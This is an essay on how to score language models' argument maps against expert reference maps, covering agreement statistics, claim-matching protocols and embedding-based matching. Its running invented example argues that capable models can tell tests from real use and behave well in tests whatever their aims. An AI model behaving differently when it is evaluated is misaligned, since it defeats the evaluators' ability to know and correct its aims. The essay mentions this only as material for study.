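# Scoring a model's argument map against expert reference maps

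## What an argument map contains, and why experts draw different ones

An argument map is a graph whose nodes are claims and whose links show which claims support or attack others. Teachers of critical thinking use these maps with students, and policy analysts use them to clarify debates. Researchers in argument mining, the branch of language processing that extracts arguments from text, want computers to draw them. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* that drawing a detailed map of a relatively short text by hand can take hundreds or even thousands of hours.

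A language model can produce a map far faster than a person can, but someone still has to check whether the map is good. The obvious way is to compare it with a reference map, which is an expert's map of the same text. This is hard, mostly because two competent experts can draw different maps of one text and both be right.

### The parts of a map

A premise is a claim that an author offers in support of another claim, the conclusion. The same sentence can serve as either. Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing practical argumentation*, compare being a premise to being an answer, because both depend on what the author is using a sentence to do, not on its form or content. Words like "therefore" and "because" can help a mapper tell premises from conclusions, but they are not a reliable guide.

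Some premises support a conclusion only in combination. "The pump runs on mains power" and "the mains is down" together support "the pump has stopped", but neither gives it much support alone. Other premises support a conclusion independently, as when a rusted girder and a cracked pier each give a reason to close a bridge. Many mapping conventions show the difference by joining the premises that belong together and drawing one arrow from the group to the conclusion. If every premise gets its own arrow instead, readers can't tell joint premises from separate reasons.

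An intermediate conclusion rests on some claims and supports another. A map's support structure is the full set of links from premises to conclusions.

Attacks also take different forms, including rebuttals, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion, and undercuts, which challenge the step from premises to conclusion but not the conclusion itself. Both appear in the Microtext Argumentative Corpus, a set of 112 short texts that expert annotators split into 576 segments and linked by support and attack. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses the corpus as test material.

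An argument map can also include implicit premises, which the argument needs but the text does not state. An argument with such a gap is called an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter give the example of someone who reasons from a forecast of rain to the advice to take an umbrella. The step needs a rule, roughly that one should take an umbrella when rain is forecast. Speakers leave such rules out because listeners can fill them in.

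Implicit premises are common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a language-model pipeline to build 3,175 explicit versions of arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and other sources. On average, about 41% of the premises in each version were implicit, ranging from about 36% in a set of synthetic fallacious arguments to 52% in the 2010 edition of a debaters' handbook. These figures describe what the pipeline filled in, and human experts might have filled in more or less.

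Brun and Betz point out that even a complete argument has many presuppositions, and that a mapper who wrote them all out would be making a mistake. The map should contain only what the argument needs in order to work, and experts can disagree about what that is.

### Marking up a text and reconstructing its argument

There are two different ways to make an argument map. In span mark-up, an annotator selects stretches of the text, labels each one as a claim or a premise, and links them, so every node is a quotation. The method still leaves room for choice about how much text to select. Li and colleagues note that a premise in one large corpus, IAM, is a full clause, while in another, ARIES, it is the shortest sufficient span.

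In reconstruction, the mapper restates the argument as explicit premises and conclusions. Brun and Betz list four operations: deleting digressions and rhetoric, reformulating unclear sentences, rearranging the material into premises and conclusion, and adding what is missing. Betz and Richardson (2021) present *DeepA2*, a framework for training language models to reconstruct arguments, with its own metrics and logic checks. They describe reconstruction as a creative task that goes beyond annotation and in effect generates a new text.

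A grader can compare two maps made of quotations by checking whether they cover the same words. If the maps contain rewritten claims instead, the grader has to decide which claims in the model's map mean the same as claims in the expert's, a task known as claim matching. For an implicit premise, the source has no passage that settles whether two claims match.

Scoring a model's argument maps is useful because much writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, reaches conclusions that nobody can check. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no accepted method of resolution, though people can still make progress by debating arguments. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that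 the part of alignment research closest to philosophy and futurism is especially hard to evaluate, and that the human track record there looks worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which it defines partly by the condition that human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

One response is to grade how models handle arguments instead of grading their answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) do this in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* by testing how well models judge arguments. Recovering an essay's argument seems to be a more basic skill, because a model that gets the premises wrong will judge a different argument from the one in the essay. Mapping is therefore a candidate test of whether a model can help with such work, but not a sufficient one, because a model could map an essay perfectly without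 knowing whether its premises are true.

### Two goals that pull apart

Betz and Richardson set two goals for a reconstruction. It should be systematically correct, which includes being transparent, free of circularity and irrelevant premises, and deductively valid (the premises, true or not, imply the conclusion). It should also be exegetically adequate, or close to the text. For example, its premises reformulate parts of the text, or a reader can trace its line of inference there.

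Arguments in ordinary prose are rarely valid as written, so a mapper who wants validity has to add or sharpen claims, and each change moves the map away from what the author wrote. Brun and Betz describe this as a tension between charity, which favours the strongest version of an argument, and accuracy, which favours the actual wording. They hold that adding a premise always reduces accuracy, even when it is the charitable thing to do. Charity and accuracy both come in degrees, no formula determines how to trade one for the other, and several reconstructions often remain plausible.

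Betz and Richardson illustrate this with a short text on human embryos. Its author holds that destroying embryos is unethical, and gives as the basic reason that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings intentionally. They offer two reconstructions and call them equally legitimate. In slightly altered wording:

| | Category version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Premise from the text | Killing innocent human beings is impermissible. | Killing innocent human beings is wrong. |
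| Supplied premise | A human embryo is an innocent human being. | If killing innocent human beings is wrong, then killing a human embryo is wrong. |
| Conclusion | Killing a human embryo is impermissible. | Killing a human embryo is wrong. |

Both versions are valid. The category version commits the author to a definite claim about what an embryo is, so a critic can easily see what to dispute. The conditional version commits the author to less but gives no reason to accept the conditional. Both also omit the word "intentionally", which makes the premise broader than the one in the text, a change even careful mappers make. An expert who drew one version would have no good grounds for marking the other wrong, but a grader using only the category version as a reference would find one of its premises missing from the conditional version.

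The same thing happens with a sentence from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which Betz has reconstructed differently with two co-authors. Singer writes that either an animal in a psychology experiment is not like us, in which case there is no reason to perform the experiment, or it is like us, in which case we ought not to do to it what would be outrageous if done to one of us. Brun and Betz stay near the wording, with three premises and an either-or conclusion. Betz and Richardson, adapting the example, use two premises and conclude flatly that performing the experiment is wrong. Their version is cleaner, but it turns "no reason to perform it" into "wrong to perform it", which is a stronger claim.

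In *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, a 2024 dissertation on the reliability of argument mapping, Cacean finds leeway in the choice of nodes, the relations between them, and the granularity, meaning how finely a map divides the argument into claims and steps. Cacean argues that in many cases no refinement of the annotation guidelines will make annotators agree, because the text allows more than one reading. Most argument-mining projects nevertheless write detailed guidelines and expect trained annotators to converge.

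Granularity is probably the easiest of these to see. A source text doesn't determine how many intermediate steps a map should place between a premise and a claim. Feng and Hunter prompted a language model to bridge that gap once with a single step and once with six.

### One small argument and four maps

The following text is invented, as are the four maps of it.

> Capable models can tell tests from real use. Models that can do this will behave well in tests whatever their aims. So capable models' good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about their aims.

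Seven claims appear in the maps or the text. Only three of them are in the text.

| Label | Claim | In the text? |
|---|---|---|
| p | Capable models can tell tests from real use. | yes |
| q | Models that can tell will behave well in tests whatever their aims. | yes |
| r | Capable models will behave well in tests whatever their aims. | no |
| s | If a model will behave well in tests whatever its aims, its good test behaviour says little about its aims. | no |
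| c | Capable models' good test behaviour says little about their aims. | yes |
| u | Tests are expensive. | no |
| k | If p, then c. | no |

Two experts, A and B, and two models, M and N, each map the text. A plus sign joins premises that jointly support a conclusion, and each link from a premise to a conclusion counts as one edge.

| Map | Support structure | Claims | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | p + q + s → c | 4 | 3 |
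| Expert B | p + q → r, then r + s → c | 5 | 4 |
| Model M | p + q → r, then r + u → c | 5 | 4 |
| Model N | p + k → c | 3 | 2 |

The experts agree on the substance. Both saw that the text jumps from how models will behave to what their behaviour reveals, and both supplied s to close the gap. Expert B also wrote out the intermediate conclusion r, while Expert A went straight to the final conclusion. Map A is a little closer to the text and map B is a little easier to follow, but neither is a mistake. Real experts would probably differ more. They might well word s differently or replace it with a stronger premise.

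Map M has the same number of claims and edges as map B, the same two-step shape and a correct first step, but it has u where s should be. Ryu and colleagues split faithfulness, the requirement that a reconstruction preserve the content and intent of the argument without adding or distorting anything, into accuracy, completeness and parsimony. Map M fails on completeness because it omits s, the premise the last step depends on. It fails on parsimony because u is about the cost of tests, which the author never mentioned and which has no bearing on the conclusion.

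Map N has a subtler fault, which is that it leaves out the text's reasoning. Everything in the map is either in the text or hard to object to, and c does follow from p and k. But the text gives a reason, q, why telling tests from real use matters. Map N omits both q and s, and instead uses the bare conditional k to get from p to c.

Bare conditionals are sometimes acceptable, and the conditional version of the embryo argument contains one. Ryu and colleagues use a connecting premise of that form to make non-deductive arguments valid. Brun and Betz suggest starting the search for a missing premise with the "logical minimum", a conditional from the given premises to the given conclusion. In the embryo text, the author gives one reason, and the conditional stands in for something unsaid. In the invented text, the author gives two reasons, so the logical minimum would be "if p and q, then c",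 but k takes the place of one of those reasons.

Even the proper logical minimum can be too weak. Brun and Betz discuss an argument by the economist John Harsanyi about using the maximin principle to choose between a job in New York and a job in Chicago. Under this principle, one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A conditional about those two jobs would make the inference valid, but it is a much less plausible statement of the principle than the general rule. By the same reasoning, s, which holds for any model, is a better repair than a conditional that only restates the step from p and q to c.

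### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Most grading schemes count matches and then summarise the counts. Suppose, in an example separate from the four maps, that an expert's map has eight claims and a model's map has five, four of which match claims in the expert's map.

Precision is the share of the model's items that are in the reference, here 4/5 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the reference's items that the model found, here 4/8 = 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean:

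$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 + 0.50} \approx 0.62$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't score well by listing only a few safe claims. A model that listed only one of the eight claims would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. The ordinary average of those is 0.56, but F1 is 0.22. The same arithmetic works for links.

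Cohen's kappa answers a different question, which is how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Let two people look at 20 pairs of claims and decide for each pair whether the claims mean the same. Both answer "same" on 6 pairs and "different" on 10, and they split on the other 4, with each of them answering "same" alone on 2. Observed agreement *o* is 16/20 = 0.80. Each rater answered "same" 8 times in 20, so two raters answering at random at those rates would agree with probability *e* = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Then

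$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for argument maps because most pairs of claims, one from each map, obviously don't match. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 pairs as matching, with no overlap. They still agree on the other 90 pairs, but kappa is about −0.05, which better reflects their failure to agree on any match.

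Experts tend to agree more on narrow tasks. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for experts who marked only major claims and premises in student essays. For the IAM corpus, they report an alpha, another agreement coefficient, of 0.79 for the spans and 0.57 for the links between evidence and claims. So these annotators disagreed most about the links, which make a map more than a list. An alpha of 0.57 is not enough to establish that their work was sloppy. Kirschner, Eckle-Kohler and Gurevych, whom Cacean quotes, object that all the coefficients they used to measure agreement presuppose a single correct annotation, when in many cases "several correct solutions exist". If one annotator drew map A and another drew map B, the difference would lower the coefficient, as mistakes would.

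## Human raters matching claims: a test on textbook arguments

The most direct way to match a model's claims with an expert's is to have a person do it. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) did this for short textbook arguments. They also ran a reduced version of the system on two public datasets with a much stricter matching rule, and its scores fell sharply.

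### Grading against a textbook's diagrams

The system prompts a language model in stages. The model lists the claims in a text, picks out the main conclusion, finds the claims that support or attack it, then does the same for those claims, and so on down the graph. Optional stages merge overlapping claims, rewrite claims to stand alone, mark which premises work jointly, add implicit premises and identify undercuts.

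The test set contains 42 arguments from a Brazilian textbook by Marcus Sacrini. They cover everyday and philosophical topics and average 332 characters in length. In one, thieves could have fled down a long corridor or a short one. A guard in the long corridor saw nothing, and he is too professional to have been asleep, so the thieves must have taken the short one. Sacrini's diagram of each argument was used as its reference map.

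Grading had three levels. At the component level, a colleague with experience in argument mining compared each claim in the system's graph with each claim in Sacrini's diagram and decided whether the two claims had the same content. At the structure and global levels, two other people rated each graph from 1 to 3 on five criteria, after practising on five examples and helping to refine the guidelines. The agreement figures below give the share of arguments on which these two raters chose the same rating.

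| Level | Judgement | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Claims found | one | precision 80.3, recall 72.9, F1 75.7 |
| Component | Main conclusion found | one | accuracy 92.5 |
| Component | Links between claims | one | accuracy 80.6 |
| Structure | Implicit premises | two | 2.86 (agreement 0.95) |
| Structure | Undercuts | two | 2.90 (0.88) |
| Structure | Joint or separate premises | two | 2.85 (0.80) |
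| Global | Completeness | two | 2.96 (0.97) |
| Global | Faithfulness | two | 2.92 (0.88) |

The F1 is a little below 76.4, the harmonic mean of the two figures beside it, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each argument and then averaged the scores.

Pirozelli and colleagues made graphs with three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but they report only the one set of scores in the table and don't say which model it belongs to. The scores may be from GPT-5-mini, which they call a good compromise between quality and cost. They also made only one set of graphs per model, so the scores don't reflect the considerable variation they noticed between runs.

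The number of arguments is slightly uncertain too. No whole number of correct conclusions out of 42 gives 92.5%, but 37 out of 40 does. The agreement of 0.80 is also possible with 40 arguments but not with 42. Two arguments seem to be missing from the scoring.

### Weak points in the design

One person made all the component-level judgements, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. Pirozelli and colleagues considered the task straightforward, and most of it probably was. But they ignored differences in tense, voice and modal verbs on the grounds that these do not affect the content of an argument, and modal verbs often do affect it. If the invented text had said that models which can spot a test *may* behave well in it whatever their aims, the argument would be weaker, and a map with "will" in place of "may" would misreport it.

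The grading also allowed alternative readings at the structure and global levels, where the two raters used Sacrini's diagrams only as a point of comparison. At the component level, a claim had to match the diagram. The system often merged two sentences that Sacrini had kept apart, and it lost points for this even though Pirozelli and colleagues say both versions were valid. The F1 of 75.7 therefore probably understates how well the system found the content.

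The link score has a more serious problem because Pirozelli and colleagues left out every argument in which the two graphs shared fewer than two claims, and the system did worst on those arguments. They don't report how many they left out. The rule also lets a map score well by containing very little. Map N shares only p and c with Expert A's map, and both maps link p to c, so N gets every checkable link right despite leaving out q and s. Map M shares p, q and c with A's map but connects p and q to c through r. If only direct links between shared claims count, M gets none of them right.

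The ratings are so close to the maximum that the agreement figures carry little information. Judgements about joint and separate premises, for example, average 2.85. If both raters used only 2s and 3s, and gave 3s equally often, each gave a 3 about 85% of the time. They would then agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75% of arguments. They actually agreed on 80%, which makes kappa about 0.2. The same estimate gives about 0.2 for faithfulness and about 0.8 for implicit premises. Pirozelli and colleagues did not report kappa because it is unreliable when scores are this skewed, and one or two changed ratings would move these estimates a lot. Using harder arguments would fix this by spreading out the ratings.

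The undercut score is even less informative. Only eight of the 40 arguments contained undercuts, and the rubric gives a 3 when an argument doesn't need one, so most graphs could get full marks without including any. The average of 2.90 means the graphs lost about four points in total. If they lost all of them on the eight arguments with undercuts, those eight averaged about 2.5. The agreement of 0.88 means the raters disagreed on five arguments, and if all five were among the eight, the raters agreed on only three of the arguments with undercuts.

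The paper's illustrations are another reason for caution. One printed graph contains the same implicit premise twice, word for word. The graph of the corridor argument has three versions of the idea that a well-trained guard would not sleep on duty. The raters were supposed to mark down redundant implicit premises, but with an average score of 2.86, they are unlikely to have done so often.

### The same system under exact matching

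The two public datasets are AAEC, a corpus of persuasive student essays, and AbstRCT, a corpus of medical abstracts about randomised trials. For these, Pirozelli and colleagues counted a claim as found only if the system's span matched the annotators' exactly, so a span with one extra word counted as a miss. They compared the results with those of a system that Morio and colleagues had trained on several such corpora and published in 2022.

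| F1 score | AAEC essays | AbstRCT abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, system finds them itself | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Links, system finds the claims itself | 0.41 | 20.8 |
| Links, correct claims supplied | 22.9 | 51.5 |
| Claims, Morio and colleagues | 85.2 | 70.9 |
| Links, Morio and colleagues | 55.7 | 39.7 |

Link scores fall most because a link counts only if the claims at both ends match. In the abstracts, about 60% of claims match, so both ends of a link should match about 36% of the time. The link score is 51.5 when correct claims are supplied, and 36% of that is about 18.5, close to the actual 20.8.

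Supplying the correct claims raises the link score by about 22 points on the essays and 31 on the abstracts. Only part of this gain is due to the matching rule, because supplying the claims restores those the system missed altogether as well as correcting slightly misplaced boundaries. Pirozelli and colleagues ran a second analysis that helps separate the two effects. They paired the system's claims with the annotators' claims to maximise the overlap in characters, and counted a pair as a match if the overlap passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the F1 for claims is about 82 on the essays and 68 on the abstracts. Loosening the rule gains about 50 points on the essays but only about 8 on the abstracts, where most of the errors must be real differences in what the system picked out.

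The figures for the essays aren't quite consistent. In the second analysis, F1 falls almost to zero when the overlap has to be perfect, yet the main results give 33.0 for exact matches. The two calculations may treat punctuation or spacing differently. Either way, the gain of 50 points is approximate.

Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding the claims is the main bottleneck. I think this explains too little of their system's low score on links in the essays. Their system scores 22.9 even when given every claim, while Morio and colleagues' system scores 55.7 and has to find the claims itself. On the abstracts, Pirozelli and colleagues report beating that system by almost 12 points, but only their system was given the correct claims.

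The benchmark essays are also much longer than the textbook arguments, and for the benchmarks Pirozelli and colleagues switched off most of the optional stages, including the merging and rewriting of claims. They also measured links differently. The textbook score of 80.6 is accuracy among claims the two graphs share, while the essay score of 22.9 is an F1 over all links, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

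The annotation schemes differ as well. AAEC contains 402 essays from an online forum. According to *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), its guidelines let annotators link two claims only within the same paragraph. A model that links a premise to a claim two paragraphs away breaks this rule, even if the link is sensible.

Exact matching is also stricter than the standard some researchers apply to their own annotators. For *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), three annotators marked up German school essays, and the researchers compared links wherever at least two annotators had chosen spans that overlapped by 75% or more. Even with this allowance, agreement (alpha) was 0.58 for links, compared with 0.81 for claims and premises.

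### Grading student maps against a master map

Education researchers have compared maps by hand for decades. Many of their studies use concept maps, in which students join terms such as "learning" and "practice" with labelled arrows. Some studies give the raters a master map drawn by the teacher.

*Concept Map Assessment of Classroom Learning* (McClure, Sonak and Suen, 1999) is the most useful of these studies. Six pairs of raters scored the same 63 student maps using three methods. For each method, one pair had the master map and the other didn't. Holistic raters gave each map one mark out of ten. Link-by-link raters gave each labelled arrow up to three points. Structural raters also gave points for levels of hierarchy and for links between branches. The figures below show reliability, which here is the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the maps rather than disagreement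 about which maps are better.

| Method | Without master map | With master map |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Link by link | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Structural | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The master map helped the raters only when they judged one link at a time. McClure and colleagues suggest that the other methods already strained the raters' working memory, and that keeping a second map in mind added to the strain. The link-by-link method with a master map took about 3.7 minutes per map, compared with 1.4 minutes for holistic marking without one.

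This supports matching claim by claim over asking a rater how similar two maps look, but the evidence is weak. Each method had only two raters, so a difference between methods could come from the people rather than the method. The pair with the best result also reported the most familiarity with the material. Every student worked from the same list of 20 terms, so nobody had to decide whether two differently worded nodes meant the same thing, which is the hard part of matching argument maps.

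The reliability figures also leave out how harsh each rater is overall. That makes sense for ranking students, but a benchmark reports an absolute score, so a harsh rater adds error. When I include harshness, using the variances that McClure and colleagues published, the reliability of 0.76 falls to about 0.55.

Argument diagrams seem to be harder to grade than concept maps in school subjects. Shavelson and Schultz found agreement above 0.90 for concept maps in high-school chemistry. In *Assessing Argument Diagrams in an Ill-defined Domain*, Pinkwart, Lynch and colleagues asked two legal experts to grade 57 law students' diagrams of a US Supreme Court argument. The researchers put both experts' grades on one scale and shifted one set so that the averages were equal. The experts' agreement was then 0.74, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

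Kappa was 0.83 for the diagrams that both experts placed near the top or bottom of the scale, and only 0.10 for those that at least one expert placed in the middle. Part of this contrast arises because sorting diagrams by their grades leaves a narrow range in the middle, which lowers kappa. The low agreement is still a reason for caution when comparing two fairly good models. Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, in *Computational Argument as a Diagnostic Tool*, extended the study to two more cases and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 between the experts' initial rankings. One diagram got 1 out of 12 from one expert and 9 out of 12 from the other.

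Some researchers don't use a reference map. Chalmers (2025), in *A Web Application for Generating Argument Maps for Essays Using LLMs*, judged model-made maps qualitatively by comparing them with the student essays. This avoids penalising a map for differing from one expert's reading, but it doesn't produce a score that another team could reproduce.

### A protocol for matching claims

The following procedure draws on these studies and tries to avoid the problems in the textbook test.

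1. Have two raters practise on texts outside the test set, compare their answers and tighten the rules. Lynch and colleagues had their experts do this with six diagrams from a different case.

2. Hide where each map came from. Give each map a random ID and each rater a different order, as Lynch and colleagues did. They also slipped one expert's own diagram into the other expert's pile. Doing the same with a second expert's map shows how high a good map can be expected to score. The same raters should grade every model's map of a given text. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of student essays, one teacher marked both drafts by each student for this reason, so that a harsh teacher would be equally harsh on both.

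3. Compare the maps one claim at a time and record "same", "partial" or "no match". Two claims are the same if, read in context, anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A match is partial if one claim is stronger or weaker than the other, or covers only part of it. Sharing a topic is not enough. Ignore tense and voice, but not words such as "may", "must" and "most". The middle category is there because partly right answers cause much of the trouble. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), teachers marking short answers as right or wrong agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75, and typically split over answers that left out something important or added something wrong.

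4. Judge what the map contains, not what its author could have meant. The coders for *ArguAgent* (2026), who graded short science arguments, had a similar instruction not to infer reasoning that a student hadn't stated. It matters even more with a fluent model, whose vague claims are easy to read charitably.

5. If two claims in one map together say what a single claim says in the other, record them as a group, so that a scorer can decide later how much credit to give. A claim that merely follows from two others is not a group match. For example, r follows from p and q, but it leaves out the reason for believing it.

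6. Score the claims in the text separately from the claims a mapper has supplied, because no passage can settle a dispute about a supplied claim. If an implicit premise doesn't match the reference, they should also note whether it would close the same gap in the reasoning. A different but adequate premise is then visible in the results, even though it earns no credit as a match.

7. Let both raters finish before they discuss anything, have a third person settle the remaining disagreements, and keep the original ratings. Use those to report agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that treats "partial" as lying between the other two answers.

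Raw agreement overstates how well annotators agree on the last step. In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), annotators agreed on 94% of possible support links, but alpha was only 0.49 because the great majority of pairs had no link.

Reporting the direction of disagreements also helps. In Harrell's *Visualizing Arguments Improves Critical Thinking Skills*, pairs of coders marked philosophy students' analyses of short arguments, with kappas from 0.55 to 0.76. On each test, between about 68% and 90% of the disagreements ran in one direction, because one coder in each pair was stricter. A lopsided split suggests that the raters apply different thresholds, which clearer rules might fix. An even split more likely means that the cases themselves are unclear.

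### Claim scores for the four maps

Matching is easy in the invented argument because identical claims have identical labels. Map M contains p, q, r, u and c, and Expert A's map contains p, q, s and c. Three claims match, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. Against Expert B's map, which also contains r, four claims match and F1 rises to 0.80.

| Map | All claims, against A | All claims, against B | Stated claims, against either | Supplied claims, against A | Supplied claims, against B |
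|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model N | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert B | 0.89 | – | 1.00 | 0.67 | – |

Expert B scores 0.89 against Expert A, losing points only for writing out r, so a model can score below 1 without making a mistake. When M is scored against A, the irrelevant claim u lowers its score exactly as much as r does, because all unmatched claims have equal weight in F1.

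M's score of 0.80 against B looks close to an expert's score, even though M lacks s. Scoring the stated and supplied claims separately shows that M includes every claim stated in the text but matches none of A's supplied claims. N loses points on both kinds of claim.

The rule for partial matches can change the ranking. Suppose a generous rater gives N's bare conditional k half a point for resembling s, since both connect earlier claims to the conclusion. N's F1 against A then rises from 0.57 to 0.71, and N ranks above M. Under the protocol, k gets no points, because playing a similar role in the argument does not make two claims match.

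## Embeddings and language models as judges of whether two claims match

Two people can compare the claims in a few dozen maps by hand, but they can't grade several models on hundreds of essays, because two maps of 30 claims each already give 900 pairs to compare. Software can do the matching instead, either by measuring how similar two claims are or by asking a language model whether they mean the same thing.

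### From pair scores to a map score

Automatic matching usually takes three steps.

1. Score every pair of claims, one from each map. Five claims in the model's map and four in the reference make 20 pairs.
2. Decide which pairs match. The loose rule accepts every pair above a threshold. The strict rule first chooses a one-to-one assignment, in which no claim belongs to two pairs, and then drops the pairs below the threshold.
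3. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the matches, just as with human matching.

Matching the highest-scoring pair of claims first can miss the best overall assignment. Suppose a model's first claim scores 0.9 with reference claim X and 0.8 with Y, while its second claim scores 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. A program that takes the best pair first matches the first claim to X, which leaves the second claim with Y at 0.1. Matching the first claim to Y and the second to X raises the total from 1.0 to 1.6, and both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the assignment with the highest total without trying them all.

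The simplest pair score is word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two claims share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. In the invented argument, q and r are different claims, but they share 9 of 13 words and score 0.69. The table shows F1 against Expert A's map when word overlap is used to match claims.

| Matching rule | Model M | Model N | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
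| Correct matches | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| One-to-one, threshold 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Threshold 0.5 only | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| One-to-one, threshold 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The second row is right, but only because matching claims in this example have identical wording. Without the one-to-one rule, r counts as a match for q, and N's bare conditional k counts as a match for c because it contains every word of c. Expert B also benefits, which is arguably fair because writing out r was not a mistake.

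Lowering the threshold does more harm. Claim r in map M and claim s in Expert A's map are both unmatched, but they share enough words to score 0.35. At a threshold of 0.3 they count as a match, so M gets the same score as Expert B's map despite lacking s.

An early system for grading whole maps used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Lenz, Sahitaj and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs*, defined the similarity of a reference claim *u* and a generated claim *v* as

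$$\text{sim}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\text{dist}(u,v)}{\max(|u|,|v|)}$$

where the bars stand for length. Each reference claim goes with its most similar generated claim, and no generated claim can serve twice. The claim score is a weighted average of the similarities, so even a poor pairing earns something.

This measure gives a lower score when the program divides the text differently from the expert. If an expert's node holds two sentences of equal length and the program puts each in its own node, the expert's node is matched to only one of them and scores about 0.5, although the program found all the text. The average score was 0.46 on ten German texts about education and 0.62 on English student essays. It rose to 0.80 on a version of the essays that Lenz and colleagues had relabelled by sentence to suit their program, which suggests that differences in how the text was divided caused much of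 the lower score on the original essays.

### Similar wording, different claims

Edit distance is reasonable when both maps quote the source, but in a reconstruction wording is a poor guide in both directions.

| Claim | Changed version | Same claim? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models can tell tests from real use. | Capable models cannot tell tests from real use. | no | 0.78 |
| All capable models can tell tests from real use. | Some capable models can tell tests from real use. | no | 0.80 |
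| If a model will behave well in tests whatever its aims, its good test behaviour says little about its aims. | If a model's good test behaviour says little about its aims, it will behave well in tests whatever its aims. | no | 0.94 |
| Capable models can tell tests from real use. | Advanced systems notice whether someone is evaluating them or relying on them. | yes | 0 |

The third row reverses s. The reversed claim is false if good behaviour in the tests is uninformative for some other reason, such as poor test design. It still has the highest overlap in the table, while the only faithful restatement has none.

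Embeddings should help with the last row. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using embeddings that depend on context. It averages the similarities in each direction to get precision and recall, then combines them into an F1. BLEURT is a language model fine-tuned to predict the ratings that people would give.

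Embeddings handle paraphrase better than word counts do, but they still have trouble with reversals of meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a check in a working AI agent system that was supposed to catch rewritten instructions that drifted from the original, by flagging any with a cosine similarity below 0.60. The check approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, along with all 15 faithful ones. One rewrite turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should", a change that matters in an argument map, was among the changes the check handled worst.

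The embeddings did carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold typically moved by about 0.26 between pairs with high and low word overlap, and a grader with one fixed threshold can't adjust for that. Frias's test sets are small and have a single annotator, so the exact figures may not hold for other data, but the weakness is well known. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also found that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple negation test.

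Benchmark builders still use these measures. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) uses BERTScore to score generated arguments, including warrants, a kind of implicit premise. Average scores range from 0.79 to 0.87 across eleven models and three ways of prompting. On the benchmark's reasoning tasks, which have labels as answers and are scored with F1, the same models range from 0.23 to 0.56.

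BERTScores can still help rank models when they fall within a narrow range. When people rated counterarguments from four of these models, each trained in two ways, the highest BERTScore (0.825) went with the highest rating for argumentativeness, 3.5 out of 5, and the lowest (0.781) went with two of the lower ratings, 2.1 and 2.5. BERTScore may be usable for comparing systems over many texts. Deciding whether one claim matches another is harder, and ranking systems is not evidence that BERTScore can do this.

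### Testing entailment in both directions

A stricter test, close to the matching rule for human raters, is whether each claim entails the other. Models trained for natural language inference check this by classifying the first of two texts as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither.

In principle this handles the three bad matches in the table. A claim and its negation contradict each other. "All capable models" entails "some capable models", provided there are any, but not the other way round. Neither a conditional nor its reverse entails the other. If entailment holds in only one direction, the claim that entails the other is stronger, and a grader can record a partial match.

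The test depends on the inference model, and these models can fail on unfamiliar text. Frias tried one as a replacement for cosine similarity. On the first set of rewrites, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a changed one 83% of the time. On a second set, written separately, the rate fell to 53%, which is about chance.

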